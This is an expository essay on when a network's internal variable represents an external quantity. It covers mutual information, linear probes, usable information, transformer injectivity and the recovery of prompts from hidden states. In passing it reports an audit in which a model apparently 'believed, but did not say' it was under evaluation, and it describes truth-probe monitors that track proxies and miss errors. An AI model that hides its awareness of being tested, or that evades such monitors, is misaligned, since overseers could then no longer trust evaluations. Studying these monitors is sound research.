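# When does an internal variable of a neural network represent an external quantity? Mutual information, decodability, control tasks and causal abstraction as criteria

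## What does it mean to say that a network's internal variable represents something?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by computing many intermediate numbers. Researchers often report that some of these numbers represent something. For example, they may report that one layer of a language model represents parts of speech, or that a pattern inside a chatbot represents whether a statement is true. The word "represent" has no agreed meaning in such reports. Machine-learning researchers often apply it to any intermediate state, while philosophers and neuroscientists usually mean more by it and have argued for decades about how much more. The argument now matters in practice because people hope to use a model's internal state to find out what information the model has and whether its output contradicts that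 information.

### Activations and probes

Networks like those behind today's chatbots are made of layers, each of which does arithmetic on lists of numbers and outputs new lists. These numbers are the network's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. In a transformer, the design of nearly all large language models, each word or piece of a word has its own running list. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its result to it. Researchers call the list the residual stream and can copy it after any layer.

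The internal variable H can be any measurable part of this state, such as one neuron's value, a layer's full list of values, or a direction in that layer, meaning a fixed weighted sum of its values. The external quantity Z is the property of the input or the world that H supposedly represents.

Researchers can't tell that a sentence was in French by looking at several thousand activations, so they train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to do it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of an English-French translation network. The researcher runs the network on many sentences whose language is known and records the first hidden layer's activations. The probe guesses the language from those activations, at random to begin with. Training adjusts the probe's parameters slightly after each mistake and continues until the error stops falling. The translation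 network stays fixed throughout.

The most common probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. Their scores are meaningful only on data that weren't used to train them, and the choice of those data matters a lot. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make this point for neuroscience, where the same method is called decoding. If a decoder is trained on brain responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tested on new recordings for the same two photographs, it should succeed almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because the two pictures produce different patterns there. Its success shows that a region carries information about the pictures, but not that the region separates cats from dogs in general. To test that, the researcher has to use other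 cats and other dogs.

The decodability of Z from H is a probe's success at predicting Z from H on held-out data. Researchers have taken a good score as a sign of the representation's quality, or of how easily information can be extracted from it, and a poor score as a sign that the property is missing. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that some of these assumptions hold up better than others.

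### Three claims under one word

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, is used to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation depends on three assumptions. The first is that BERT's activations differ systematically between nouns and verbs, and so carry information about part of speech. The second is that the later layers use this information to classify the sentence. The third is that the activations are about part of speech rather than something that merely correlates with it, so they can be wrong for this sentence. Harding calls the three criteria Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and offers them as building blocks for a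 theory of representation, without insisting that they define it.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and have no effect on anything the system does. We can also know how a state is used without knowing what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives its snap at passing prey, but they still disagree about whether the activity there represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving spot.

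Baker and colleagues illustrate representational error with someone who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the wrong side of an object. The brain states involved carry as much information about the object's position as before, so if representing meant only carrying information, they would not be misrepresenting that position. Information alone also does not settle which quantity a state represents, since a state that correlates with one external quantity normally correlates with others.

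Baker and colleagues sort existing uses of "representation" by how much they demand (information, usable information, or information actually used). They decline to rank these uses, on the ground that they serve different research projects. That works for a review across fields but less well for a safety audit, where somebody will act on the claim that a variable represents something. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, set a higher bar than Harding does. They also require that the state be the only one playing its causal role, so that the behaviour fails without it. Artificial networks would often fail this test simply because they are highly redundant, and a second copy of the information can take over when a researcher removes the first.

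### Entropy and mutual information

"Carries information" has an exact meaning, which comes from information theory. The entropy of Z is the average surprise, in bits, of learning its value:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

(Textbooks write entropy as H. Here H is the internal variable, hence "Ent".) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has 0. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, once H is known:

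$$\mathrm{Ent}(Z \mid H) = \sum_h p(h)\,\mathrm{Ent}(Z \mid H = h)$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(Z;H) = \mathrm{Ent}(Z) - \mathrm{Ent}(Z \mid H)$$

Suppose half the sentences that reach the translation network are French and half are English, and that one neuron is on for three quarters of the French sentences and one quarter of the English ones. Before we observe the neuron, the uncertainty about a sentence's language is 1 bit. If the neuron is on, the sentence is French with probability 3/4, and the remaining uncertainty is $-(\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 + \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14) \approx 0.81$ bits. If it is off, the sentence is English with probability 3/4, so the remaining uncertainty is the same. The neuron therefore carries about 0.19 bits of information about the language, even though guessing French when it is on and English when it is off would be right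 75% of the time.

A probe's training loss gives a lower bound on this quantity. The loss is the average surprise at the correct label, given the probabilities that the probe assigned, and Harding explains that its expected value can never fall below Ent(Z | H). If a probe reached a loss of 0.85 bits on the neuron above, the mutual information would therefore be at least 0.15 bits. A better probe might reveal more, so the loss does not give an upper bound.

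### Information that the system can exploit

In a recent paper, Yetman argues that some of what language models do depends on representations, a claim worth defending only if "representation" has a strict enough meaning. Yetman's account starts from the two ideas just described, information and its availability to a reader. On this account, a system's internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient but takes no position on whether each is necessary, so a state that fails one of them might still represent something.

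The argument for the information condition is that representations are stand-ins. To think about something that is not in front of you, you need access to something else that stands for it. The stand-in may be crude, as anyone's idea of Toronto is, but it has to carry some information about the thing. Formally, the condition requires only that the mutual information I between the two be greater than zero. Yetman expects real cases to be far above this minimum, since a system with limited resources would gain little from using a proxy that carries almost no information. On its own, the condition would still count almost everything as a representation, because nearly all things correlate slightly with one another. It is also symmetrical, so smoke carries exactly as much information about fire as fire does about smoke.

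Requiring information to be exploitable rules out some candidate representations. Yetman argues that information is not a substance and causes nothing by itself, so "using information" has to mean that the system's behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits what the state is about. A map of Toronto meets this condition if its owner can navigate with it, but not if the owner can only mop up spilled milk with it, because the street plan plays no part in mopping.

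In practice, Yetman tests for exploitability with small linear probes. An elaborate probe might extract information that the network never could, but if a small linear probe can extract it, surely the network can too. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may be able to extract information that a small linear probe can't.

The inference from the child to the network is weaker than the analogy suggests. A deep network could learn any function that a small linear probe can learn, but the layers above H are already trained and may not compute the probe's function. A successful simple probe shows that H has a format that some network of this kind could use. To show that this network does use it, a researcher must test the conditions on behaviour and causal role by altering H and observing the output.

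Yetman rejects Harding's misrepresentation criterion on the grounds that accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map upside down will get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well on the highways. This is a fair objection to making error part of the test for whether something is a representation. However, it does not provide a way to tell what a given state is about, and Yetman says that the paper has no account of how content is determined.

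### A model that "knows" its answer is false

Developers already make claims that depend on what it means for a network's internal variable to represent something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found cases where the model "believed, but did not say" that it was under evaluation. A more everyday claim of this kind is that a language model knows when its answer is false. If it does, a monitor could read the relevant state and warn the user.

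Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied what such a monitor would be reading. They gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, 12,293 factual sentences to complete, and it got 3,506 right. They then sorted the errors by cutting the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the sentence and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. In 1,406 errors, the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers. These errors relied on real associations with the subject, as in "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." In the other 7,381, the name made less difference, as when a model makes up a birthplace for someone it has no knowledge of.

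Probes on the state at the last word separated the made-up answers from correct ones with a score of 0.93, but the score for errors of the Obama type was only 0.69. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the state mainly reflects whether the model is recalling stored information about the subject, and only incidentally whether the answer is true.

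Someone who had tested the probe only on obscure names would have seen the 0.93 and might well have concluded that the model represents whether its statements are false. The activations did carry information about falsehood on that test, but they represented something else, and a monitor built on the probe would have missed many errors like the Obama one. Those errors are concentrated on well-known subjects, which are presumably the ones people ask about most. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that other truth probes track other proxies, such as whether the response complies with an instruction.

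A probe can also score well on a state that the model's answer doesn't depend on. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, had models from four families play a European scholar of the year 1500. In that role, the models affirmed 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent normally, and the readings of truth probes shifted along with the answers. Removing the directions the probes had found reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13 per cent. The result covers only linear probes, but the answers in these models seem to have depended mostly on something other than those directions.

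### The criteria and a two-bit example

Five criteria for representation recur in this literature.

- **Mutual information:** H represents Z if knowing H reduces uncertainty about Z by enough, however hard H is to read.
- **Decodability:** a probe from a stated family, such as the linear ones, must be able to predict Z from H on held-out data.
- **Selectivity:** the probe must do clearly better on Z than on a control task, whose labels are random and which it can learn only by memorising.
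- **Use:** when a researcher alters what H carries about Z, the network's behaviour must change to match.
- **Causal abstraction:** a simple algorithm that contains Z as a variable must behave like the network when a researcher makes matching interventions in both.

A two-bit example is small enough that we can apply every criterion to it. The input is a pair of independent fair coin flips, a and b, each 0 or 1. The external quantity is Z = a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The network stores the input using either code C1 = (a, b), which keeps both bits unchanged, or code C2 = (a, a XOR b), which replaces the second bit with Z.

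| a | b | Z = a XOR b | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The second entry of C2 is Z. C1 has no entry for Z, but its two bits together determine Z. Whether that is enough for C1 to represent Z depends on the criterion.

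## Does high mutual information show that a variable represents a quantity?

Unlike the other criteria, mutual information has the advantage of not requiring a choice about what kind of decoder counts. In the two-bit example, a linear probe can read Z = a XOR b from code C2 but not from C1, because no weighted sum of a and b is high when the bits differ and low when they agree. C1 still contains Z's value, since anyone can work it out by comparing the two bits, and both codes have the maximum possible mutual information with Z. Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible transformation of a network's activations, so it detects a quantity even when the network stores it in an unfamiliar format.

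In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) based an account of the purpose of probing on these advantages. People often loosely describe a probe as a way to find out how much a representation encodes about some property of language. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally and treat the probe only as a tool for estimating the mutual information I(Z;H).

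### Why the best probe is the biggest one that works

Let q(z | h) be the probability that a probe gives to label z when it reads the state h, and let p(z | h) be the true probability. The probe's expected loss, its cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Z\mid H)\right]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(Z\mid H)\right]}_{\mathrm{Ent}(Z\mid H)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Z\mid H)}{q(Z\mid H)}\right]}_{\text{the probe's own error}}$$

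The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. This is why a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(Z;H) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Ent}(Z) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(Z\mid H)\right]$$

The gap between the two sides is the probe's error, so a better probe always gives a tighter estimate, even if it is a deep network. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple so that they would reveal structure in the representation rather than learn the task themselves. Pimentel and colleagues call this distinction between revealing structure and learning the task a false dichotomy. If a probe can learn the task from H and perform it correctly on new data, then H contains the information, and in their view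 there is nothing further to ask. Zhu and Rudzicz replied in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) that the distinction is valid in information-theoretic terms too.

A large number of bits may still be unimpressive. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a dictionary would do well at tagging without any sentence to look at. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare H with a stripped-down version of itself, c(H), and call c a control function. Their control functions reduce BERT's state for a word to the identity of that word and then look up a fixed vector for it. The vector for "love" is then the same in "love is blind", where the word is the subject, and in "greed can blind love", where it is the object. The gain is the information that H carries beyond c(H):

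$$\mathcal{G} = I(Z;H) - I(Z;c(H)) = \mathrm{Ent}(Z\mid c(H)) - \mathrm{Ent}(Z\mid H)$$

They measured this gain in eleven languages by comparing a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. For every estimate, they trained 50 neural networks of varying size as probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the gain over fastText as a share of the labels' total entropy. Dependency labels name the grammatical relation between two words.

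| Language | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| English | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Finnish | −2.0% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | −0.8% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Tamil | −3.5% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | −4.2% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 2.8% | 8.0% |

BERT beat the word-only baseline on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On dependency labels, it beat the baseline in all eleven, but by at most 12%. English part-of-speech tags have 3.61 bits of entropy, of which the fastText vectors left 0.39 bits unexplained and BERT left 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues take this to mean that part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, and so is not very informative to probe for.

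The six negative estimates of the gain must be wrong, because c(H) is a function of H and so can't carry more information than H does. The estimated gain is the difference between two cross-entropies, each too high by its own probe's error, and in those six languages the BERT probe had the larger error. The positive estimates contain the same kind of error, and we don't know whether it makes them too high or too low.

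A second baseline in the same experiments replaced the fastText vectors with vectors that the probe had to learn from scratch for each word, and the part-of-speech gains rose to between 7% and 31%. Both baselines contain essentially the same information, the identity of the word, so with perfect probes the two sets of gains would have agreed. They differed because, with limited data, a probe learns more easily from one kind of vector than from the other, and mutual information is not supposed to depend on ease of learning. Pimentel and colleagues end by asking for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

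### An injective network passes for every quantity

In a passage headed "You Know Nothing, BERT", Pimentel and colleagues also proved a result that undermines their own criterion. The proof depends on the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no function of a variable carries more information about Z than the variable itself.

Let X be the network's input and let H = f(X), where f is the part of the network below H. The inequality gives

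$$I(Z;H) = I(Z;f(X)) \le I(Z;X)$$

so the state never carries more about Z than the input does. Now suppose that f is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different states. Then we can recover X from H with the inverse function, and the inequality also applies in the other direction:

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;f^{-1}(H)) \le I(Z;H)$$

The two together give I(Z;H) = I(Z;X). The argument assumes nothing about Z and only that f is injective, so the equality holds for every Z and every injective network.

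In the two-bit example, Z has 1 bit of entropy. Code C1 determines both a and b, and therefore Z, so I(Z;C1) = 1 bit. Code C2 includes Z, so I(Z;C2) is also 1 bit. Both codes also carry all the information about any other quantity determined by the two bits, including all 16 yes-or-no functions of a and b. For example, "a AND b" has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, and both codes carry all of that information, though neither has an entry for "a AND b". If full mutual information were enough for representation, both codes would represent all 16 functions equally well.

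Gain has the same problem. For a perfect probe and an injective network, it equals the information that the sentence adds about the label once we know the word. This is a property of the language, such as Turkish or Korean, so any other injective network would give the same number. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that a perfect probe yields insights about language and not about the representations.

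The consequence is most serious for claims about knowledge. Whether a sentence is true depends on the sentence and the world, and since there is only one actual world, the truth value is a function of the sentence. (Sentences like "it is raining" also need a time and place, but most of the statements used to test language models do not.) If half the sentences in a test set are true, their truth value has 1 bit of entropy, and the activations of any injective network have 1 bit of mutual information with it, even if the network has random weights and has not been trained on any text. The same holds for properties that nobody can determine in practice. The digits of a very large number determine whether it is prime, so the random network's activations also have maximal mutual information with whether the number is prime.

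A test of whether a model knows something should distinguish models that know it from models that don't. Mutual information between the truth and a model's internal state can't do this when the state is an injective function of the input, because the mutual information is already at its maximum before training.

### Are real networks injective?

An untrained network with random weights is injective with probability one if all its layers have the same width and its activation function is strictly increasing. This is because a random square matrix has an inverse with probability one, which makes each layer reversible. Injectivity is harder to guarantee in transformers, because their normalisation layers discard the scale of their input and their attention layers average information from many positions into one. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share a state, reasoning that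 there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves injectivity instead of assuming it. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind behind today's chatbots, where the state at each position depends only on the tokens (words or pieces of words) up to that point. It does not cover BERT. With probability one over the random choice of initial weights, any two different prompts within the context limit give different final states at the last token, both before training and after any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes below 1.

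The proof starts with two fixed prompts, s and s′, and treats the distance between their states as a function of the weights θ:

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide when D is zero. Every component of the network, such as attention or normalisation, is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Combinations of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, the polynomial x² − 1 is zero at two points, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either.

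We still have to show that D is not zero everywhere, which requires only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off everything except the token's own embedding (its initial vector) and its position. If they differ earlier, we can set one attention head so that the last position copies from the first place where they differ. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the collision set for this pair with probability one. Since there are finitely many prompts within the context limit, the weights also fall outside the collision sets of all pairs with probability one.

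Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision stays at zero during training. Each gradient step is a real-analytic map that can't send a region of possible weights with positive volume into one with zero volume. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the analysis to individual layers. At any given layer, the network is either non-injective for all weights or injective for almost all of them.

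They also searched for collisions in models that people use, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in each model. They counted two states as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other, and found none. The closest pair in Llama's final layer was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states and added every possible next token to each. This produced over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

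### Reading the prompt back out

If a state identifies the prompt, the prompt should be recoverable. Nikolaou and colleagues recover it with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then holds this token fixed, tries candidates for the second position, and continues to the end of the prompt. It needs at most as many trials as the length of the prompt times the size of the vocabulary, and it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

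According to the theorem, the last state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from it. Approximate recovery is already possible. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder, trained on prompts and the states they produce, that reconstructs the gist of a prompt from a single state, a vector of 2,048 numbers.

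Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. Their method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the target state, and only then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps. SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster. Most of the slower method's failures were common function words, whose vectors lie close together, so it mainly shows where neighbouring tokens are hard to tell apart.

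These results matter for privacy, since anyone who stores such states is in effect storing the user's text. They are weaker evidence about representation, because SIPIT recovers the prompt by running the model again on thousands of guesses, and no later layer does anything like that. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) leaves open how the recoverable signal relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

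### What finite precision changes

The theorem applies to real numbers, but computers round them. A state made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has at most 2 to the power 65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber these values once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, however, rather than ordinary text.

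Rounding the activations themselves matters most. Von Strauss tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models on a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions at normal precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a few collisions appeared, mostly in the deepest layers. As the context grew longer, the distance between states also shrank relative to the number of tokens that differed. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which changes the function the network computes while leaving its states finely graded. Von Strauss also notes that the proof doesn't cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision updates, both of which are common.

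None of this makes mutual information an adequate criterion. A few collisions among rare prompts would lower I(Z;H) by a negligible amount, and only if the colliding prompts also differed in Z. For practical purposes, a full layer of an ordinary language model has the same mutual information with any property of the prompt as the prompt itself does.

### Estimates that move when the quantity doesn't

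Researchers encountered a version of this problem before it came up for language models. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks and measured I(X;H), the information that a layer H retains about the input X. It rose and then fell during training, and they proposed that networks generalise well because they compress their inputs. Their networks were deterministic, and the inputs were 4,096 equally likely patterns, so X had 12 bits of entropy.

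Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the true value can't have changed. With an activation function that always increases, such as tanh, almost every choice of weights sends different patterns to different states. I(X;H) is then 12 bits in every layer throughout training, even in layers with very few neurons, because arbitrarily small differences in a neuron's value can distinguish inputs. With continuous inputs, I(X;H) is infinite, as Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove for several common activation functions and almost all weights in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*.

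The curves moved because the experimenters sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins and computed the information from the bins. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the fall with tanh neurons, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, most outputs end up in the two extreme bins, and the estimate for a single neuron drops towards 1 bit. With ReLU neurons, which have no upper limit, the fall disappeared. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimate approaches the constant 12 bits as the bins shrink, and that the coarse version measures how tightly the states of similar inputs cluster. Clustering is a real property of a network, but it depends on the distances between states, which mutual information ignores.

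*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out that I(Z;H) is finite when Z has finitely many labels. It is at most Ent(Z), and a good enough estimator should get close to the true value. But if H is injective, that value is a constant we could have worked out without looking at the network.

The number of samples limits how much mutual information can be confirmed, which matters for quantities with many bits. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers methods that compute a lower bound from N samples and are correct at least 99% of the time for any distribution. It proves that such a bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If N samples contain no repeats, they may come from a distribution with an astronomical number of values, or from one with only a few times N²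 values, since N draws from the smaller distribution would usually contain no repeats either. A method that is reliable for every distribution has to allow for the smaller one, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy.

A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits. This is no obstacle for parts of speech, which have fewer than 4. But a random 20-token prompt from Llama's vocabulary has about 340 bits, and no amount of sampling that anyone could afford would certify, without assumptions about the distribution, that a state retains them all. (Nikolaou and colleagues avoid the limit because they reason about the network's function.)

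Estimators without guarantees may still be useful. McAllester and Stratos recommend one that subtracts one cross-entropy from another. Like the estimated gain, its result may be too high or too low. Song and Ermon (2020) found in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that several popular alternatives violate basic properties of mutual information, including the data-processing inequality.

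### Where the measure still discriminates

Mutual information becomes informative again when H can't hold the whole input, for example when H is only the second entry of a code in the two-bit example. The full codes C1 and C2 carry the same information about Z, but their second entries don't. In C1 the second entry is b, which carries 0 bits about Z because both values of Z remain equally likely once b is known. In C2 the second entry is Z itself, which carries 1 bit.

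The same holds for single neurons if they are read coarsely. Recording only whether a neuron is on or off gives at most 1 bit, so high mutual information with a particular Z is a real finding. This doesn't hold for the neuron's exact value, because its later digits could in principle identify the prompt. A search through single neurons can also miss information that neurons carry only jointly, as in C1, where the two entries together carry all the information about Z but neither carries any alone.

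Noise has a similar effect. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden neuron of a network that reads handwritten digits. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the network made 51 errors, compared with 50 without noise. In a network like this, I(X;H) is finite and corresponds roughly to the number of groups of inputs that the noise leaves distinguishable. Estimating it takes many samples. In one experiment, their theory required 4 billion samples to guarantee a reasonable error, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

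However, the noise has to be part of the network. If researchers add it only for the measurement, the mutual information they get depends partly on the noise they choose, and Saxe and colleagues describe networks that compute exactly the same outputs but have different mutual information. Networks built to run at very low precision avoid this problem because their states actually take few values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that the mutual information in such networks can be computed exactly and is not trivial.

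A value near zero is more useful than a high one. If I(Z;H) is zero, no probe can predict Z from H better than chance, so H doesn't represent Z. A failed probe can't establish that the value is zero, because a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on I(Z;H). The data-processing inequality sometimes can, because it implies that if the input carries no information about Z, neither does any state the network computes from it. For example, if safety testers drew their prompts from exactly the same distribution as real users' prompts, no state computed from a single prompt could carry information about whether the model was being tested, however capable the model was. In practice test prompts differ from real ones, but a state still can't carry more information about testing than those differences provide.

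So far the weights have been treated as fixed and known, so a reader could in principle invert the network. The remaining option is to treat the trained weights as random variables, which Saxe and colleagues mention may avoid infinite values. This also changes the answer in the two-bit example. Suppose the network uses C1 or C2 with equal probability and the reader doesn't know which. Both codes give the same Z if the state is (0, 0) or (0, 1), but opposite values if it is (1, 0) or (1, 1). The reader therefore learns Z in half the states and nothing about it in the other half, so the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.5. For a large random network the reader would learn far less, much like someone with an encrypted message and no key. But a probe gets labelled examples from one particular network, and these gradually reveal which code it uses, so the measure doesn't describe the probe's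 situation very well.

Mutual information comes closer to measuring what we mean by knowledge when we treat the world as unknown. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the capital of an invented country is Tarn or Velm, and someone writes training texts to match. We then give a network the sentence "The capital is Tarn." Whether the sentence is true depends on the coin, so the sentence alone carries no information about its truth. An untrained network's state carries none either, because its weights don't depend on the coin. The state of a network trained on the texts can carry up to 1 bit, and any information it carries must have come from training.

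This version separates the trained network from the random one, as a test of knowledge should. It doesn't show that the state is about truth, because "Tarn" would also be the more familiar word in one set of texts. It is also hard to apply, because it requires networks trained in more than one possible world. Researchers can do that with invented facts and small models, but to test the facts a chatbot learned in its original training, they would have to retrain it on text from a world where those facts were different.

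## Does it help to count only the information a simple reader can extract?

Codes C1 and C2 have the same mutual information with Z because the measure puts no limit on the reader's computing power. Similarly, an enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but the people who intercept them can't work out the plans. Cryptographers therefore ask what an adversary with limited resources can learn. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the same question to machine learning in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

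### Information relative to a reader

Their definition starts from a set of allowed predictors, the predictive family V. Each member f gives a probability distribution over Z, either after seeing H, written f[H], or after seeing nothing, written f[∅]. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that members of the family can reach or approach:

$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid H) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[H](Z)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\right]$$

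The V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Z) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid H)$$

Probing experiments already estimate V-information. For the linear family, the estimate is the loss from always predicting the label frequencies minus the test loss of a trained linear probe.

Xu and colleagues add one condition, which they call optional ignorance. The family must include predictors that give the same prediction whatever the value of H, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero. Under this condition, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when H and Z are independent.

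If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. Another choice of V relates V-information to R², a statistic that many probing papers report. Suppose Z is a number, such as a city's latitude, and V contains the predictors that output a bell curve with variance 1/2 whose centre is a linear function of H. With natural logarithms, the surprise is the squared error plus a constant. V-information is then the variance of Z minus the variance that the best linear regression leaves unexplained, which equals R² times the variance of Z.

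The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. It holds for mutual information because an unrestricted reader of H can always apply a function t to H itself. A reader from a limited family may be unable to compute t, so applying t beforehand can increase the information it extracts. Decrypting a message raises its usable information from almost nothing, and a layer of a network can likewise raise the usable information about a property of its input. V-information is also asymmetrical, unlike mutual information. Multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring the product is hard, so for a reader with realistic resources, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product does about them.

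### The two codes under a logistic probe

A logistic probe computes a score s, a weighted sum of its two inputs plus a constant, and gives Z = 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Write s₀₁ for its score when code C1 is (0, 1), and so on. Whatever the weights are,

$$s_{00} + s_{11} = s_{01} + s_{10}$$

because each side contains both weights once and the constant twice. To predict Z, the probe needs negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which would make the left side negative and the right side positive. The surprise is a convex function of the score, so the best compromise is a score of 0 everywhere. The probe then gives each label a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit, so the V-information from C1 to Z is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

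With C2, the probe can put no weight on a and a large weight on the second entry, so that the score is k when Z = 1 and −k when Z = 0. The loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)), which is 0.07 bits at k = 3 and approaches 0 as k grows, so the V-information is 1 bit.

Replacing the second bit with the XOR of the two bits turns C1 into C2 and C2 back into C1, so the codes are relabellings of each other. Going from C1 to C2 adds one bit of usable information about Z but removes one bit about b, because a logistic probe gets 0 bits about b from C2.

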